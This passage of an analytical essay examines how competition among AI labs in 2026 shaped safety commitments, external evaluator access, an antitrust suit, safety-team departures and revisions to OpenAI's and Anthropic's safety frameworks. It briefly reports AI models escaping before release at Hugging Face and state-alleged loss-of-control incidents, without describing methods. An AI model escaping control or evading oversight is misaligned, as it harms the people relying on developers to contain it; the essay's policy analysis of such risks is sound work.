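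The White House, by contrast, opposed a slowdown. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as the blogger Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Romero mentions the cynical reading that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing, but he prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and OpenAI somewhat later at more than $1 trillion. Companies have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus anyway, so having a plan for dealing with them would help. Investors would presumably like an actual slowdown much less, unless every competitor slowed down too.

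Staff alarm, break-ins and political pressure all increased between July and September, so their effects can't be separated by timing. The break-ins probably had the largest effect, because they frightened employees, executives and politicians. Anthropic's call in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, had drawn no comparable response from its rivals.

### What changed by December

The four leaders hadn't agreed to the same thing. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version wouldn't address models that escape before release, as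 happened at Hugging Face.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compared the proposal with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists helped to keep DNA research from outrunning safety. It warned that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. The record so far supports the warning. On 28 August, nine days before Pachocki's essay, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and no frontier lab seems to have announced a general slowdown of its research since the essay. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up by October.

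The most concrete change was access for outside evaluators, which is also the clearest test in this sequence of whether one lab matched the other. On 12 September, Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. OpenAI had already let METR and another group investigate the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic's new idea was to make outside access permanent.

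On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. Earlier that week Reuters had revealed that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic had since become more flexible. On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme, on very different terms, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

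| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Short pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved employees |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A narrow task for each. METR's first is to study one large training run |
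| Publication | No veto. Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI can remove confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

The details of METR's access come from CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The details of OpenAI's programme come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR appears in both columns, so the evaluator's competence can't explain the difference in access.

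Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but he thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, though such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. None can read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

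Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It chooses its own evaluators, and METR was the only one with the highest level of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Still, by 5 November METR had used its access to publish two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report.

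OpenAI's response fits the prediction that a lab will copy a rival in the least demanding form that is acceptable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so to keep staff. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week evaluators were haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. All three now think the company is retreating from that promise. A lab that had made the promise mainly to keep its safety researchers would have had good reason to keep these three.

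OpenAI attributed the programme partly to the government. By mid-October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent assessments. OpenAI cited this accord, not Altman's promise, when it announced its four assessors. California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have announced anything like METR's access at Anthropic, although their researchers are also free to leave.

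### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to let companies hold safety talks. Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

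The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid copying a rival. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must present facts that suggest an actual agreement, because companies often behave alike for reasons of their own. So if OpenAI slowed down because it feared losing researchers or another break-in, that would be an independent decision and probably legal, but slowing down because Anthropic had promised to do the same might not be.

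Four executives endorsing one plan within days looks suspicious, but they did it in public, and Altman had already told his staff much the same. The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which will be difficult if the labs never slowed down.

An actual agreement between labs might violate antitrust law even if its motive were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. That case resembles a joint slowdown by AI labs, except that pollution controls protect the public and the labs say they want to delay technology that endangers it.

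Concern about such cases predates the suit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argued in 2025 that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from useful cooperation on safety. Lawfare called a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem, and quoted a leading company's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a conditional promise makes sense in a race because it removes most of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to use it as evidence in an antitrust case.

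The suit will probably make the matching hypothesis harder to test, because an executive who follows a rival's safety position now has a legal reason to describe the decision as the company's own.

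## Can competition for staff also weaken safety positions?

Researchers who change jobs can bring good safety ideas to their new lab, but they leave their old lab with fewer people to object to its plans. Many researchers want to work wherever progress is fastest, so a lab that slows down alone may lose some of them. Labs in a close race have also begun to make safety promises that depend on what their rivals do. Competition for customers and for the technical lead probably explains this better than competition for staff.

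### Losing the people who object

Suppose 30 people in a lab of 100 are seriously worried about safety, and 20 of them leave. The lab then has 10 worried people out of 80, so their share has fallen from 30% to 12.5%. If the replacements are about as likely to be worried as the remaining staff, the share stays at about 12.5%.

In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, including Sutskever and Leike. That week, OpenAI closed its superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved some of its members to other groups, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. In December 2023, OpenAI had credited ten people, not counting administrators and communications staff, on an announcement of grants for superalignment research. Only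 three of them still worked there in May.

El Observador lists five more people who left OpenAI between May and November 2024 and publicly criticised it or expressed doubts. Todor Markov thought the company's Charter could become a smokescreen that did nothing to control commercial decisions. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

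Competition for staff explains only some of these departures. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. Schulman followed in August to concentrate on alignment, though he said he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Kokotajlo went into forecasting. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher in Transformer's count, over alleged leaks.

Eight people were also only about 1% of OpenAI's staff, which numbered about 770 in November 2023. If 30% of those 770 were worried (an invented figure), losing eight of them would have lowered the share to 29.3%. If OpenAI had then doubled its staff, and only 10% of the new hires were worried, the share would have fallen to about 20%. Rapid hiring can therefore reduce the share of worried staff much more than a few departures do. But a headcount understates the loss of someone as senior as Sutskever.

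### Did OpenAI become less careful?

OpenAI released a revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) eleven months after Leike left. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It also allowed itself to lower some safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly. But it began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger and adopted two kinds of report that it says parallel Anthropic's.

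OpenAI also kept closing safety teams, dissolving its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, OpenAI had created Mission Alignment in 2024 to keep the development of AGI true to the company's mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist. He had left the company by August 2026, as had the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

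The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but both agree that separate leaders now handle biological risks and cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only that February, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. His move shows that safety staff also move to OpenAI, though hiring one senior person evidently wasn't enough to keep the team in its old form.

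OpenAI's practices became stricter in August 2026, after these departures. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began monitoring far more of its training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking abilities as its reasons, so the stricter practices apparently resulted from a serious scare, after years of internal criticism had failed to bring them about.

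OpenAI's safety framework was less ready for the emergency. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "critical" level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, and it was still rewriting the framework eleven days later. On 3 September it released Astra as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger.

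There isn't good evidence that the departures caused OpenAI to weaken its positions. Leike said he had disagreed with its leaders about core priorities "for quite some time", and his team was short of computing power before he resigned. So at least one of OpenAI's leading critics left because of its priorities. His absence may have made later changes easier, but an outsider can't tell whether he would have stopped any of them.

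A lab can weaken its safety position without first losing its internal critics. Anthropic was gaining safety researchers while OpenAI was losing them, yet Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026.

Critics who stay can also become quieter. Engadget reported that the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October wrote that the company's messages about them may have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The same month, David Robinson, who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, wrote in The Atlantic that he had resigned because he thought OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. The company replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according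 to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

### What a slowdown costs in staff

A lab that slows down may keep some worried employees who would otherwise have left, but it may lose others who want to train the best model in the world. Let w be the share of staff who are worried, a the fall in their chance of leaving, and b the rise in everybody else's. The slowdown helps the lab keep people overall if

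wa > (1 − w)b

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slowdown makes worried staff 20 percentage points less likely to leave and other staff 5 points more likely to. In the lab of 100 with 30 worried people, the slowdown keeps 6 people who would have left and loses 3.5 who would have stayed. After 20 of the worried people have gone, the same slowdown keeps only 2 and still loses 3.5. It reduces departures only if worried people make up more than 5/(20 + 5), or 20%, of the staff. So after a lab loses many of its worried staff, a slowdown that would once have helped it keep people can instead increase departures.

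There is little evidence that real researchers behave like this. Some researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, so they might well dislike a slowdown, and Weng's reported return to OpenAI suggests that the fastest kind of research attracts people. But none of these people was reacting to a lab slowing down for safety.

OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 are the closest thing to a direct test of whether competition for staff weakens safety positions. The company admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Frustration with such delays could make researchers more open to recruiters.

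There are no well-known cases of anyone leaving because of it, though. The main pause in training lasted only two weeks, and Anthropic was pausing some of its own training while it investigated similar incidents, so a frustrated researcher had no obviously faster lab to join. A year-long slowdown at one lab would be a much better test, but no frontier lab has tried one.

Researchers may also want more computing power for safety work, as Leike did when he complained that his safety team had too little. In August OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into its new secure environments, which presumably made the restrictions easier for those researchers to accept. Many other employees want the option of slowing down, and "Pacing the Frontier" ended with 1,386 signatures, according to El Observador. If the whole industry slowed down together, as the signatories hoped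 to make possible, no rival could offer a faster place to work.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The permission that OpenAI gave itself in 2025 applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system with "high" or "critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, provided that it

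- judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that another developer's reckless release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that danger. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from a model without safeguards, the safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop fewer of them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed the clause under "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape" and mentioned neither staff nor customers.

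The clause attracted criticism (Fortune, 2025), but its conditions are stricter than a simple right to copy a rival. They are also hard for outsiders to enforce, because OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, and almost any safeguards are more protective than none. Small increases can also add up. If five labs in turn each add 1 percentage point to the risk by relaxing their safeguards, each can call its own contribution small, but the total rises by 5 points. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause yet.

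### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy included a promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic retained that promise when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, but in February 2026 it replaced the promise with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever happens and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

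An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets out what the company still promises. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
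| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that situation, although in April it added that it may consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is a big omission because Anthropic also wrote that such a race "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

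The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile, because it applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful, and one careless company is enough to void it. With five competitors, each independently having an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might find the highest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". According to PC Gamer, Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted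 by Firstpost.

Competition here could mean competition for staff, customers or the technical lead. Anthropic's policy explicitly addresses the technical lead. In it, Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy doesn't mention staff as a reason.

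Customers probably mattered more than Anthropic's explanation implies. People familiar with the figures told the Financial Times that Anthropic's annual revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's had reached about $40 billion by August, according to ETV Bharat. Losing 5% of its revenue for a year would cost OpenAI $2 billion, as much as losing 400 researchers worth $5 million each.

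Fear of losing staff is a particularly weak explanation for why Anthropic changed its safety policy. The company keeps more of its staff than OpenAI does, and many joined because of its reputation for safety, so weakening a famous safety promise was more likely to drive people away than to keep them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned two weeks before the change, writing of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". But he gave no specific examples, so his resignation can't be tied to the policy. When Coxon left in September, he said Anthropic understood the danger but was trapped in a race to be first.

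### What worried researchers can do together

Worried researchers who leave one lab often join another, where they may achieve more. Suppose the 20 people who left the first lab all join a second one, where 40 of 100 people are already worried. The second lab now has 60 worried people out of 120, or half its staff. There are still 70 worried people across the two labs, but those in the second may have enough colleagues, computing power and management support to do work that a scattered minority couldn't.

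Anthropic has some evidence that its policy has had influence. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and that it activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. Some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers. OpenAI's acknowledgement that its new reports parallel Anthropic's is better evidence, because it comes from the company that followed Anthropic's example.

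Whether it helps for safety researchers to gather at one lab depends on the work they do. Other labs can copy a published method for blocking dangerous requests, so it matters little where its inventors work. But a researcher at Anthropic can't notice that a training run at OpenAI is going wrong or argue in the meeting that decides whether to stop it. If a disaster could start at any frontier lab, an excellent safety team at one doesn't make up for too few critics at another.

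### When each effect should dominate

The effects of competition on safety should therefore depend on how burdensome a safeguard is, how many staff are worried and how close the race is.

| Conditions | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A safeguard is cheap and public, and many hard-to-replace staff want it | Labs copy it, and competition for staff improves safety |
| Worried staff can easily move to a more careful lab, while their old lab grows quickly | The old lab loses its internal critics, especially for decisions that outsiders can't see |
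| One lab considers a long slowdown alone, few of its staff are worried, and rivals are hiring | Slowing down costs it staff as well as sales |
| Several labs are almost level and at least one is careless | Conditional promises allow the others to weaken their safeguards |

A clear technical lead should reduce the last two pressures, because customers and ambitious researchers have nowhere better to go. An enforceable agreement among all the labs would have a similar effect.

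Laws help only if they set a minimum standard. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). California requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a company whose framework lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is careless can do so and still meet that requirement.
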